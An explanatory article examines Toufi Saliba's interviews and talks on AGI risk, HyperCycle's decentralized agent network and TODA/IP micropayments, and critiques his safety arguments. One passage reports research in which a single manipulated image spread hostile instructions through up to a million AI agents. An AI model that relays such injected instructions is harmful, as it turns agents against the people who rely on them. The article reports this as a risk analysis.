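# Toufi Saliba's interviews and talks on AGI risk and decentralization

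## Who Toufi Saliba is and where he has spoken

Toufi Saliba runs HyperCycle, a company that sells licences for a network on which AI programs can hire and pay one another. He is also a co-author of TODA/IP, a protocol for passing value directly between two machines, and the founding chair of an AI standards group at IEEE, the international engineering association. Since early 2024 he has argued in podcasts, written interviews and conference talks that artificial general intelligence is near, that no single company or state should control it, and that a network with very many owners is the safer way to reach it. HyperCycle sells licences for such a network, so Saliba stands to gain when his listeners agree with him.

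### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad abilities at about the human level. The AGI Conference (2024), an annual research meeting, sets the threshold at machine intelligence that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Saliba's own test is whether a machine can improve itself without people. A date he gives for AGI is therefore not directly comparable with one from someone who means human-level ability.

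An AI agent is a program that uses AI to work on a task by taking actions, such as calling another service or spending money. Companies have no particular reason to trust one another's agents, and HyperCycle's business depends on that lack of trust.

A decentralized network is a network of computers with many owners, none of whom can control the whole. A company's network is not decentralized in this sense even if its servers are on five continents, because the company can still switch all of them off.

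Bitcoin and Ethereum are ledger-based blockchains, in which many computers each keep a copy of the same transaction record and agree on every addition. This stops anyone from spending the same coin twice, but each payment has to wait for the agreement, and somebody has to pay for the work. In a peer-to-peer exchange, two machines deal directly, with no bank, company or shared ledger between them. Saliba's argument for TODA/IP is that agents that buy services for a fraction of a cent can't wait for the agreement or afford the fee.

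### Career and the IEEE role

Most accounts of Saliba's earlier career come from Saliba himself. In *Navigating the AI Revolution* (2024), a written interview for the technology site HackerNoon, he told Ishan Pandey that he made his first exit from an AI business in 2002, in his early twenties. (An exit is a sale or flotation that lets a founder cash out.) In a second interview with Pandey, *How HyperCycle Is Building the Internet for AI* (2025), he said with some pride that his success rate as a founder was a little over 30%.

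The same interview names Dann Toliver as Saliba's co-author on TODA/IP. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 259* (2024), Saliba and his colleagues were trying to remove the need for a third party when two devices communicate, not to write a protocol. They needed a placeholder name and made one by combining Toufi and Dan. Dan, presumably Toliver, was a former NASA scientist whom Saliba had hired as chief technology officer. They had two reasons to keep the name: Israeli colleagues pointed out that it means "thank you" in Hebrew, and Saliba admires the work of a Japanese physicist called Toda.

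Nearly every biography of Saliba mentions a position at IEEE, but the title varies. Pandey calls him Global Chair for International Protocols for AI Security. CoinDesk's *Toufi Saliba*, the speaker listing for the cryptocurrency conference Consensus 2024, has "Internal" instead of "International". The clearest description is in *Global AI Standards*, on IEEE's own site, where Saliba presents himself as founding chair of a special interest group within the Technology and Engineering Management Society, one of IEEE's many member societies. He planned for the group to gather supporters, open-source projects and training centres, and he named no standard that it had issued. IEEE publishes its formal standards through a separate arm, the IEEE Standards Association, so the title alone does not mean that Saliba sets IEEE standards.

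The biography on that page is harder to assess. It credits Saliba's companies with several exits, some of which "ended up at Google, HP and Intel", but it does not name the companies or give the years, so readers can check little of this claim. It also credits the founders in the portfolio of PrivacyShell, his start-up incubator and security consultancy, with more than $27 billion in exits. That total covers the founders' whole careers and does not show what PrivacyShell contributed.

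The page is more useful as an early statement of his views. He probably wrote it before October 2022, since it lists him as chief executive of PrivacyShell and doesn't mention HyperCycle. He wrote that many people want to prevent AI from getting rid of humanity, whereas his group wanted to prevent some humans from using AI to attack others. He asked readers to imagine that they controlled an AI system and then handed that control to their worst enemy. He claimed that no AI in the world had a defence against this sort of attack from within. He thought regulation might work briefly in a single jurisdiction, but he preferred voluntary technical standards. These might be built around what he calls autonomous decentralized governance, in which each owner sets the rules for their own part of a network and no central vote binds the rest. He expected software that did not comply with the standards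 to lose its users.

Saliba's own example shows a difficulty with this. He observed that the worst enemy could build and license the same AI in another territory today. Someone who builds AI to attack people has little reason to adopt a voluntary standard and would not care much about losing ordinary customers.

### How HyperCycle began

HyperCycle grew out of Saliba's conversations with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who heads SingularityNET, a project for a decentralized marketplace of AI services. On The Mindplex Podcast in 2024, Goertzel recalled that he and Saliba were already discussing in 2018 how to bring TODA/IP and SingularityNET together. SingularityNET had launched in 2017 and relied on Ethereum. Goertzel said it needed TODA/IP because Ethereum transactions were too slow and expensive for very small agents to deal with one another.

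Saliba told Pandey that over 500 scientists came to an AGI summit at the Computer History Museum in California, that the summit produced a strong desire to build AGI on TODA/IP, and that he received an invitation to get involved shortly afterwards. He did not say who invited him. He told Rutt much the same story, adding that all 500 believed that what his protocol does was impossible.

AGI-21, the 2021 AGI Conference, is the best match for the meeting. The AGI Conference's *Venue* (2021) lists a public day at the museum in Mountain View on 16 October. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2021) lists sessions for a general audience that day, including a panel on transparency, decentralization and AGI ethics, followed by research papers on other days at a hotel in Palo Alto. Goertzel spoke several times. Saliba is not listed as a speaker or panellist, but this does not contradict either of his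 accounts, since he does not claim in them to have spoken on stage. He is the only source for the 500 scientists and their enthusiasm for TODA/IP.

Saliba told Pandey that he took on the leadership of HyperCycle in October 2022, a year after that meeting. Sources differ on whether he also founded the company. Rutt introduced him as co-founder on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 259 Toufi Saliba on a Peer-to-Peer Network for AI Agents* (2024), but the episode's guest biography says only that he took on the leadership. The notes to An Hour of Innovation's *Own Your AI Agent* (2026) call him the founder. Saliba himself described being invited to lead a project that others also wanted, which suggests that "co-founder" is the most he would need to claim.

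### Talks and interviews, 2024 to 2026

Saliba's conference talks came closest to AGI risk at the first Beneficial AGI Summit, held in Panama City in February 2024. The Beneficial AGI Summit's *Agenda* lists him for a 20-minute slot on the opening morning, titled "AGI's Missing Ingredient is almost here", and for an afternoon panel about decentralized technology. The setting was friendly to him, as the panel's moderator and one of its members came from SingularityNET, another member ran a SingularityNET spin-off, and HyperCycle sponsored the closing party. The organisers later counted 1,149 registrations, only 175 of them for in-person attendance. The page for the Beneficial AGI Summit (2025) in Istanbul does not list Saliba among the keynote speakers.

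He gave a talk on a similar theme at SuperAI, a technology conference, later in 2024. SuperAI's summary, *Internet of A.I* (2024), describes AI that owns itself and agents that deal with one another without a blockchain in between. It ends by encouraging people to invest. CoinDesk listed him under "Web3 AI" at Consensus, with a biography that calls the internet of AI "the highest probable path towards safer AGI".

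| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | HackerNoon, Pandey | Written interview | HyperCycle's purpose and the danger of one entity controlling AGI |
| 27–28 February 2024 | Beneficial AGI Summit, Panama City | Talk, and a panel with David Orban as moderator | Decentralized technology for beneficial AGI |
| About May 2024 | Bitcoin.com News podcast | Podcast interview | Bitcoin as money for AI agents |
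| 26 May 2024 | The Mindplex Podcast, with Lisa Rein, Ben Goertzel and the robot Desdemona | Conversation of 109 minutes | Decentralized superintelligence and who should govern it |
| 2024 | Consensus 2024, CoinDesk | Conference speaker listing | Decentralized AI and safer AGI |
| 2024 | SuperAI | Conference talk | Direct exchange between agents, from AGI to superintelligence |
| 10 September 2024 | The Jim Rutt Show, with Jim Rutt | Podcast interview | Payments between agents, and when AGI will arrive |
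| 29 April 2025 | HackerNoon, Pandey | Written interview | Communication between AI agents and HyperCycle's expansion |
| 11 February 2026 | An Hour of Innovation, with Vit Lyoshin | Podcast interview | Security and ownership of personal AI agents |

On The Mindplex Podcast, Saliba mentioned that he had spoken to a Bitcoin audience three days earlier, which dates the Bitcoin.com appearance. He said he had announced there that satoshis, the smallest units of bitcoin, could travel inside HYPC, HyperCycle's token, which he describes as a container for money rather than money itself. In his example, someone might lock up $100 million of bitcoin for two years as security for a loan, and AI agents could meanwhile use the same bitcoin to pay each other. He compared this to a farmer who borrows against his tractors and keeps using them in the field, whereas an ordinary lender would leave them in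 the garage. He added that bitcoin was a safer source of funds for the network than US dollars, because a central institution that supplies money is always the weakest link.

The comparison is incomplete because a coin, unlike a farmer's tractor, belongs to someone else once an agent has used it. When Saliba retold the announcement on Mindplex, he did not explain what secures the loan after the coin is spent.

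An undated article in the business magazine Entrepreneur, *A Silicon Valley CEO Thinks Paraguay Could Become One of the Top…*, dates from roughly the start of Saliba's time at HyperCycle, since it calls chief executive his most recent role. His only point in it is that Paraguay has clean hydroelectric power and the will to turn some of it into AI computation, which it could export to the great benefit of its economy. He gave no quantities or prices. HyperCycle had a commercial interest in Paraguay by February 2024 at the latest, when he told Pandey that hardware providers there were among the clients who would supply computing to the network. The article includes two invitations to download a HyperCycle white paper and a notice that the magazine may earn a share of sales, so it is closer to promotion than reporting.

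### How reliable the records are

Rutt's interview is the most useful because he asked the awkward questions, such as where the dollars are held and what stops the owner of a node from stealing them. He was not a complete outsider, because he had advised OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, as he mentioned on air. According to a notice at the head of the Jim Rutt Show transcript, neither the show nor Saliba has revised the text, and readers should check it before they quote. The transcript is good enough to establish Saliba's arguments in paraphrase, but too rough to support a point that depends on his exact words.

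The Mindplex transcript is worse. Speech-recognition software evidently produced it, and HyperCycle appears as "hybrid soccer", among other things. The speaker labels are also unreliable. Many of Goertzel's longest speeches are labeled as his co-host Lisa Rein's, and one block of text under her name contains both sides of an argument about whether AGI will arrive by 2029. Saliba's turns are easier to identify by his habits of speech and his references to HyperCycle. A separate problem is that Goertzel was Saliba's business partner. Goertzel did add some qualifications, but nobody in the conversation had an interest in showing that HyperCycle would not work.

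The HackerNoon interviews are good evidence of what Saliba wanted to tell the public, but weak evidence that it was true. The wording is probably his, since the answers are written and the second set still has its spelling mistakes. Each interview ends with a "Vested Interest Disclosure". According to the 2024 disclosure, Pandey has a vested interest in the companies he covers, whether through payment, media partnerships or networking. According to the 2025 disclosure, the piece is part of a business blogging programme and its author is responsible for the claims. HackerNoon also released the second interview as audio in a feed for company announcements and blog posts, as Pandey's listing there shows. Pandey's questions invite Saliba to list achievements, and none of them challenges an answer.

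The published notes for Saliba's 2026 conversation on An Hour of Innovation summarize his views in ten takeaways and give timestamps for the main topics. The wording is the show's, and some of it sounds like advertising, such as the claim that only people who own their agents will share in the new wealth. The notes are a fair guide to what Saliba and Lyoshin discussed, but readers can't tell from them how firmly Saliba made these points or whether he added reservations.

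## The Mindplex conversation, 2024: why no single owner should control AGI

Saliba made his fullest case against a single owner of AGI on The Mindplex Podcast in May 2024. Goertzel had just warned that a large company or a government might build AGI on its own servers and use it for its own ends, or that enthusiasts might release it on a badly secured decentralized network, where somebody malicious could seize it. Goertzel thought the decentralized infrastructure had to exist before AGI did, because it would be too late to design it afterwards, and Saliba agreed.

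### The argument

Saliba first argued that even a company with humanity's interests at heart today can't assure anyone that it will have them tomorrow, because the people in charge don't know this about themselves. He then suggested asking anyone who hopes to control AGI what happens if their opponent gets there first. He expected nobody to be content with that. In other words, each would-be controller already thinks control by a single owner is dangerous but makes an exception for itself.

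He also doubted that control would work at all. He said the companies admit they are building something more intelligent than themselves, yet still plan to command it. He compared this to a mosquito taking control of a city.

Saliba's alternative was a network of a billion nodes, each a licensed connection to HyperCycle with a different owner. He asked how anyone could get a billion people to agree on doing something bad. He also argued that the network could be too strong for one company to overpower. On a scale of 1 to 100, he said, a company's system might reach 63 while the network's combined intelligence reached 99. He made these numbers up to illustrate the point and offered no way to measure either quantity.

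On The Jim Rutt Show that September, Saliba restated the case with an example. He said a central entity that reaches AGI will act on its own idea of what is ethical. It might decide to eliminate people with beards, and a machine vastly more intelligent than humanity would give it plenty of ways to do so. If the whole world reached AGI together, that entity would have to persuade an AGI that answers to everybody. Saliba thought people's inability to agree on what "ethics" means, which he saw as a weakness, would then protect them.

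The mosquito comparison weakens the rest of the argument. If a less intelligent body cannot command a more intelligent one, a billion node owners can't command an AGI either. Saliba seems to accept this in part. He said that the combined AGI would be free to work out what is better, and that something more intelligent would probably make very good decisions. But then people with beards depend on the AGI's judgement, and disagreement among the owners does not protect them. Saliba trusted that judgement because he thought an AGI would have nothing to fight humans over, since there is far more matter and energy beyond the Earth. This is a weak reason, because a machine that wanted resources would presumably start with the nearest ones.

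He described to Rutt another mechanism that avoids this difficulty. Owners in different countries might each control part of the system, with the engine that interprets images in Chinese hands, the one that handles perception in American hands, and the translators in German hands. Nobody could then run the whole system without the others. This works as a check as long as nobody can replace a missing part. It weakens when one large model can do all of these jobs, as the leading companies' models increasingly can.

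### Governance without a central vote

Saliba called autonomous decentralized governance probably the most important part of the project. A node factory is a licence that can grow into as many as 1,024 nodes. Its owner sets the rules for those nodes, and selling some of them transfers the right to set their rules to the buyer. Saliba described the voting schemes of most blockchains as "kind of cute" and thought they resembled company governance, with proxy votes and a small group around a table. A node that relies on a blockchain must also accept whatever that blockchain's consensus procedure decides. He told Rutt that decentralized governance differs from democratic governance.

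Two constraints still bind every owner. A node that does not follow the common protocol cannot communicate with the others, just as Saliba cannot understand somebody who speaks to him in Turkish. Saliba said the code also contains rules that HyperCycle cannot change after a sale, and he compared them to Bitcoin's fixed schedule for issuing coins. These rules set the limit of 1,024 nodes and a wait of six months to a year before each expansion, and they require a node to prove its uptime, computing work and reputation first. He said that two audits had confirmed the owners' full control, but owners have that control only within the permanent rules. He also said that the buyers of the first 411,000 nodes learned only later that each was a factory, so the company wrote those rules by itself.

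The owners who matter may not always be people. Saliba compared the arrangement to user-centric governance, but said the user is the AI, with a human apparently in that role only at the start. If AI agents come to set the rules for most nodes, disagreements among a billion humans won't protect anyone.

Goertzel's version is more cautious. He said that a network needs voting and consensus, but that it would be foolish to let one scheme, such as one vote per person or one vote per token, decide the future of superintelligence, because every scheme has weaknesses. He wanted tools that would let many smaller networks each build and experiment with their own governance scheme. A group of nodes running his OpenCog software might use a consensus procedure among its members and work with outsiders under different rules. The governance of the whole network would emerge from these separate schemes.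 The advantage over Saliba's account is that people could compare the schemes and copy those that work. Goertzel did not explain how anybody would stop a bad scheme in the meantime.

### Hacking Moloch

Saliba does not expect a billion people to buy and run nodes out of concern about AGI. His plan is to make the safer network the more profitable one, and so "hack" Moloch, a name for competitive incentives that push everyone towards results nobody wants. For individuals there is the HyperAI box, a small computer that he said a grandfather could plug in at home. In his example, the box earns $180 a month and the owner keeps $80 after paying a $100 subscription. He did not show that any box earned this much.

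The plan reaches large companies through their customers. Saliba described discussing an example with a senior Microsoft engineer, in which a customer pays Microsoft eight cents per document for text recognition. The customer could connect this service to HyperCycle and sell it to other people's agents for ten cents. Microsoft's intelligence would then leak into the network without anyone asking permission, and Microsoft's chief executive could still tell shareholders that revenue was rising. The engineer eventually accepted the idea, but objected that nobody would be able to stop it. Saliba replied that this was the intention. He expected the same to happen to Google and Amazon, until the companies no longer thought they could control AI.

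Saliba presents this as a change of heart. He said on Mindplex that when he began leading HyperCycle he decided to make friends instead of enemies, and that he no longer wanted to fight the banks or the blockchains. He told Rutt that an earlier conflict with both had gone very badly, and that he and Goertzel used to see the centralized companies as the enemy too. Now he saw Microsoft as a collection of nodes. He put the number at 180,000 in May and 160,000 in September, without explaining what he was counting. His friendliness has limits, since he also described the profit for individual AI developers as a Trojan horse for decentralized AI.

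The text-recognition example supports his argument less than he wants, because such a network spreads the income from AI much more widely than the control over it. The customer resells Microsoft's output but never holds the model. Microsoft can raise the price, forbid resale or cancel the account, and every node that depends on the service will then fail at the same time.

### What Saliba and Goertzel concede

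Neither man claimed that decentralization guarantees safety. Saliba said that nobody can promise that even a decentralized AGI will benefit humanity, because people can't know how something more intelligent than they are will act. His argument was that nobody had yet shown him that a centralized entity was likely to be safer. This puts the burden of proof on those who favor centralization, although Saliba had not shown that a decentralized AGI was likely to be safer either.

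Somebody brought up research on dangerous pathogens, which many people do not want opened to everyone. Goertzel replied that secret government laboratories are hardly reassuring, and that neither centralized nor decentralized structures are "a magical path to safety". He said either can be done well or stupidly. He thought the hardest period would be the transition, when different owners have many AI systems somewhat more capable than humans.

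He also conceded that training a large neural network still needs a central supercomputer, although a decentralized network can handle logical reasoning, some kinds of learning, and perhaps soon the everyday running of large language models. This concession matters more than he suggested, because whoever owns that computer decides what the model learns and sees it before anybody else does. If AGI comes from this kind of training, a decentralized network can only distribute it after a single owner has made it.

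(The Jim Rutt Show's transcript seems to contain a stronger concession, a warning about how dangerous "decentralized" AGI can be. In context Saliba almost certainly said "centralized", so it would be unfair to hold this against him.)

### Where the argument fails as a safety case

Disagreement among owners blocks helpful orders as well as harmful ones. Suppose a popular agent turns out to have a dangerous fault after it has spread to millions of nodes. A company could withdraw it in an afternoon. In Saliba's network, each owner decides whether to remove it, and owners have less reason to do so the more they earn from it.

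The beards example works because the villain needs the whole world's AGI to cooperate, but much harm requires no such agreement. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a few capable agents and the money to hire them. The payment would prove only that the agents did the work, not that it was harmless.

One bad node can also corrupt others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image spread hostile instructions through as many as a million AI agents during their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so size offers little protection. If each round doubled the number of compromised agents, for example, reaching a million would take about 20 rounds and reaching a billion about 30.

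Harm can also arise when every owner means well. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both sets of rules are sensible, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Similar conflicts could arise in a system where each owner sets the rules, although a shared protocol could settle those that somebody foresees.

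Profit can have the same effect. Hammond and colleagues report that Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models that had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models preserved the resource in only 54% of cases. In such research, when one agent starts to take too much, the others often take more too. This is an example of Moloch, and Saliba's plan relies on the same desire to earn a little more. Today's models might do much better than the older ones in both experiments, but greater ability does not remove the incentive to take more.

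Hammond and colleagues also expect many agents to run on a few similar underlying models and therefore to share their faults. A billion owners would then provide far less variety than Saliba assumes. Hammond and colleagues also discuss, as a speculative possibility, groups of agents that acquire abilities or goals no single member has. Saliba hopes for this effect, since his AGI is supposed to emerge from the collaboration of many smaller systems, but he has no separate plan for what to do if the wrong goals emerge. Some of the report's suggested remedies, such as secure protocols and reputation records for agents, resemble what HyperCycle says it offers.

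There may never be a billion owners. Saliba said on Mindplex that HyperCycle began by selling nodes in bundles of 512 to distributors, resellers and computing centres. On The Jim Rutt Show he said a bundle cost $46,000, not including the HYPC tokens that turn a node into a factory. Since each factory can grow into 1,024 nodes, one bundle could become 524,288 nodes, and fewer than 2,000 bundles could produce a billion. Distributors can sell to smaller owners, but Saliba mentioned no limit on how many nodes one party may keep, and 2,000 businesses with similar interests could agree on many decisions.

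### A network nobody can stop

Saliba's pride in building something that nobody can stop is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement for IEEE, in which he asked for AI that nobody can repurpose or turn against the people without their consent. He wrote that nobody can reverse the problem or fix it afterwards, so he wanted his voluntary standards in place beforehand. If he is right that mistakes are permanent, somebody needs the power to halt a dangerous system before it spreads, and a voluntary standard doesn't provide that power.

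Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants governments to have such a power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of progress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

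Saliba's best reply is that this power is itself a form of single control. A government that can halt everyone else's training while its own agencies continue has won the race by decree, and even if its intentions are good, they may change after the next election. As Saliba predicted, Amodei answers his question about rivals by writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Both men's motives are open to suspicion. Saliba has a product to sell, and Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the proposals in Amodei's first essay on the subject all benefited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf's remedy was for public authorities to enforce rules on the industry, and distrust of a company's leaders does not by itself justify a network that no one can control.

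Amodei's best reply is that even if most companies behave safely, one defection is enough to put the public at risk. With a billion independent owners, any one of them could defect. A government that wrongly blocks a model can change its mind, or a court can overrule it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model from a network designed to have no off switch. On this point Amodei has the stronger case. Goertzel's concession about training supports his case, because a government can inspect a small number of large computing centres. Blocking a training run there would not require control over who uses the finished models, so a network with many owners could exist alongside Amodei's rules. Saliba would have to give up only the claim that nobody should be able to stop it.

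Public authority can also be divided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Rules like these depend on having a developer to hold responsible. If an agent in one country hires a second in another, which resells the work of a third, and the work causes harm, a court would first have to determine whose carelessness was to blame. Saliba's account of governance doesn't explain how it could do that.

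## The Jim Rutt Show, 2024: agents that pay each other, and when AGI arrives

HyperCycle's business depends on agents hiring one another for fractions of a cent. On The Jim Rutt Show in September 2024, Saliba explained how one such payment should work. Rutt was a good person to explain it to because he thinks about 98% of the blockchain ideas he hears don't need a blockchain.

### A page of Italian for a hundredth of a cent

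In Saliba's example, agent A needs a page translated from Italian, which agent B does well. If A promises to pay afterwards, B may work for nothing. If A pays first, B may keep the money and disappear. People solve this with a third party such as a bank. A lawyer who needs two hours for a document doesn't mind if the payment takes ten minutes, but Saliba said that an agent moves on if it gets no response within 100 milliseconds. He also guessed that the agent would pay only 0.01 cent for the page, since it has a thousand other services to buy, and he thought any third party would cost more than that to run.

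TODA/IP puts the payment inside the request. A's first message includes a file of less than 63 kilobytes, which holds the history of the money, a description of the work and A's signature. The signature gives B the 0.01 cent on condition that B completes the work. B already has a 32-character hash that summarizes the state of the whole network and changes every 10 to 15 seconds. A hash is a short code that any computer can calculate from a set of data but that nobody can feasibly forge. B checks A's file against the hash without contacting anyone else, and starts to translate. To spend the money, B sends the network a hash of the transaction and waits for it to become part of the next shared hash.

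A could double spend by sending the same file to somebody else. Coward and Toliver (2022), in *Simple Rigs Hold Fast*, offer a mathematical solution. They treat a coin as a chain of records, each including a hash of the one before. To pass the coin on, its owner adds a record, then enters the hashes of the old and new records as a pair in a second chain that both sides rely on. Only the first entry for any old record counts. If A writes one new record that pays B and another that pays agent C, only one of them can be in that first entry, so only one is valid. Coward and Toliver prove that this holds however often the coin changes hands.

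The keeper of the shared chain sees only hashes and doesn't need to know that the coin exists, so it has much less work than the keeper of a shared ledger. But the keeper is still a third party, and the coin is only as trustworthy as the shared chain. If the keeper shows one version to B and another to C, both may believe that they own the coin. Saliba answers that machines across the network form the shared hash together, so no single party keeps it. That took a long time to achieve. Toda had announced a release for the third quarter of 2017, but according to TODAQ's *Five years & thousands of R&D hours later...the TODA Protocol achieves decentralisation*, the company's first commercial service was still centralised in 2019.

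The timing also leaves a gap, because when A's message arrives, B can check that A owned the coin at the last shared hash but not what A has done since. Within the same ten seconds, A could send one coin to a thousand translators. All of them would find the proof in order and start work, but only one would get the money. Saliba told Rutt that two devices cannot use the same container in the same block of time. Coward and Toliver's proof supports this for the final record, but B has to decide before that record exists. B could hold back the translation until the next hash, but on Saliba's account A would have gone elsewhere by then. The better defence is that B loses only a hundredth of a cent and can refuse to deal with A again, provided A can't return under a new name.

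B can also cheat by returning nonsense. Payment depends on proof that B did the work, but Saliba did not explain how a machine proves that a translation is good. TODAQ treated fair exchange without an escrow agent as a separate research project, so the payment protocol evidently did not solve this problem by itself.

### Following ten dollars

Rutt had to ask three times who holds the dollars. Saliba first replied that the hashes prove who owns them, then described the software inside a node. The third time, Rutt asked where his ten dollars would be and what would stop him, as the node's owner, from stealing them after paying for translations.

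The answer was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Suppose A's owner deposits 10 USDC, a digital token that the company Circle redeems for US dollars. The contract on Ethereum holds the deposit, and A's node receives proof of the 10 USDC inside HYPC containers. After A spends one dollar on translations, its proof covers nine. B's owner can leave the dollar in the network to pay other agents or withdraw it through the contract. Running the contract costs about a dollar, sometimes two.

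B has to translate 10,000 pages at 0.01 cent each to earn that dollar, and the cash-out fee then takes all of it. Saliba accepted that owners would wait to cash out until they had accumulated a lot of money. He hoped they would never cash out most of it, because agents would spend it on other agents. Rutt compared this to the gold standard, when people traded paper notes and rarely exchanged them for gold. Saliba preferred to compare HYPC to an armoured van, which delivers the cash and drives away.

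In either comparison, somebody has to guard what backs the payments. Saliba said the contract can never pay out more than it took in. This protects the total but wouldn't stop one user from withdrawing another's share, so the contract also has to track which dollars belong to whom. Saliba said it does this by turning interchangeable dollars into numbered units, and that two audits had checked it. He called the contract CHYPC, which Hacken's *Smart Contract Code Review and Security Analysis Report for Hypercycle* (2023) covers. Hacken found a critical fault in a related crowdfunding contract that could have locked up users' funds, and gave the code ten out of ten after HyperCycle fixed it. But in Hacken's overview of the system, users exchange HYPC tokens for numbered tokens and back, and nobody deposits dollars, so the audit is weak evidence that the dollars are safe. The second audit may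 be better evidence, but Saliba did not say who carried it out.

HyperCycle's current software also seems more conventional than the system Saliba described. According to HyperCycle's *Developer Build Guide*, a program on each node, the Node Manager, keeps users' balances, checks their signed requests and deducts the charge after the work is done. The AI service doesn't handle the money. TODA/IP may still operate underneath, since the guide leaves out the blockchain internals. But a customer with a balance on B's node has to trust it to charge correctly, much as with any prepaid account.

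### Does physics rule out a payment company?

Saliba told Rutt that a company like Visa could never be fast enough, because nothing travels faster than light and a message to Visa would take more than 200 milliseconds each way. But light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres away, takes about 100 milliseconds each way. A payment company can also put servers in many cities, and a server 500 kilometres away could reply in about 5 milliseconds. If A and B are on opposite sides of the Earth, their first message takes the full 100 milliseconds with or without a payment company. Translating a page will often take longer than any of these delays.

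Saliba's argument about cost has weakened since the interview. Rutt agreed with it at the time, and complained that simple USDC transfers cost $5 or $10. But Circle now advertises USDC payments as small as $0.000001, a hundredth of Saliba's price for a page. It does this by batching, or adding up many small payments and settling them together, so a third party can be cheap enough if it doesn't settle each payment separately. Saliba can still object that users have to trust Circle, but anyone who puts USDC into HyperCycle already does. He conceded as much to Rutt when he said that some entity always has to honour a dollar. He added that bitcoin doesn't have this problem, and Rutt replied that it might go to zero.

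### The node business

A single node cost $160 in September 2024, or about $90 each in a bundle of 512. To turn it into a node factory, the buyer had to pair it with 1,024 HYPC, which brought the total to about $1,000. Saliba supposed that each of the factory's eventual 1,024 nodes might earn $10 a month, or roughly $10,000 a month altogether, over five to ten years.

Saliba compared a factory to a coffee-shop franchise. Someone buys a shop for $1 million, runs it well and earns half a million a year, but forgets that the shop itself is now worth $3 million. He wanted node owners, not Amazon's cloud business, to keep this growth in value. His example for nodes was a translation agent by Rutt that becomes popular enough to run in a thousand places and is worth $100 million. Most of the value in that example comes from the translation software, so someone who owns a factory but has no popular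 service to run on it would have little of that value.

Saliba told Rutt that HyperCycle had sold over 500,000 factories. If all of them grew to full size, there would be 512 million nodes. For each node to earn the $10 a month, customers would have to spend a total of about $61 billion a year on the nodes' services.

The sales figures Saliba gave rose from 300,000 licences in February 2024 to 411,000 in May, over 500,000 in September and 600,000 in April 2025. He told Pandey in February 2024 that users had paired about 100 million HYPC with licences and activated them on real machines, which is enough for about 98,000 licences, or a third of those sold. Those machines were building a record of uptime, but HyperCycle was still preparing to let them do paid AI work. That September, Saliba told Rutt that most people who buy nodes are lazy and don't want to run them.

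Public blockchain data only partly check Saliba's figure of half a million. In November 2024, the page for Rowe and Liendo's Ethereum licence contract, *HyperCycle License ERC721, splitting contract*, showed 4,845 tokens with 376 holders. One token can represent up to 512 licences, so this is compatible with his figure. Ownership looks concentrated, although one holder may be a reseller with many customers, and HyperCycle also sold licences on other blockchains. Rowe and Liendo write in the code that the last ten splits of a licence are "reserved for a future implementation". Ten splits, each a doubling, would produce 1,024 parts, so owners could not yet use this contract to divide a factory into its promised nodes.

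A second contract, Rowe and Cova's *HyperCycle Share ERC1155, revenue sharing contract*, shows how income is meant to reach investors. An owner locks up a licence together with its HYPC and receives tokens that carry a right to the revenue. The machine's operator deposits the income, and token holders can claim their shares after a delay of perhaps seven days. The contract pays them in HYPC, so here at least HYPC is the payment itself and not just the means of delivering it. The contract's page listed 706 holders around the end of 2024, but that figure doesn't measure customers, and neither contract counts paid AI jobs.

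Robert Moir made more modest claims than Saliba in a 2025 DefiLlama interview, *A conversation with Dr. Robert Moir, Chief science officer at HyperCycle*. A partner company was about to launch a marketplace, which he described as the first real-world example of its kind on the network. He said the task was to prove the model.

The price of HYPC also suggests that demand has been weak, though crypto prices fall for many reasons. CoinMarketCap listed the token at about $0.57 in early May 2024, when the tokens for one factory would have cost about $580. On 10 May 2026 FXEmpire listed it at about $0.008, or roughly $8 for the same number. People who bought factories for the growth in value that Saliba described have lost nearly all the money they put into the tokens, although the low price helps anyone who wants to join now.

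### The payments forecast

Saliba told Pandey in February 2024 that by 2026 "90% of machine-to-machine communications will be involved in all transactions". The wording is unclear, and in one sense card payments already fit it, since each one involves communication between computers. He probably meant what he told Rutt seven months later, that AI will make 90% of transactions, though he gave Rutt no date. On The Mindplex Podcast he had spoken of trillions and quadrillions of transactions per second.

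The best comparison is x402, a payment standard that Coinbase launched in May 2025. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) traces the name x402 to a payment feature in the original design of the web that nobody had used. According to Stellar, a blockchain foundation, an agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price, the agent authorizes a payment in a dollar-backed token, and the site delivers. The agent needs no account or subscription. Google has built x402 into its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, and Google and Visa have joined the foundation that promotes x402.

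By spring 2026 x402 had carried 109.6 million transactions worth about $15 million, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. That is about four transactions a second, averaging 14 cents each. Saliba was right that software would start to buy services from other software in small amounts, and he said so before Coinbase launched x402. But card networks handle hundreds of billions of payments a year, and with less than a month of 2026 left, his forecast is far off. Other agent payment systems, including one that Stripe and Tempo launched in March 2026, would have to handle enormous numbers of payments to change this.

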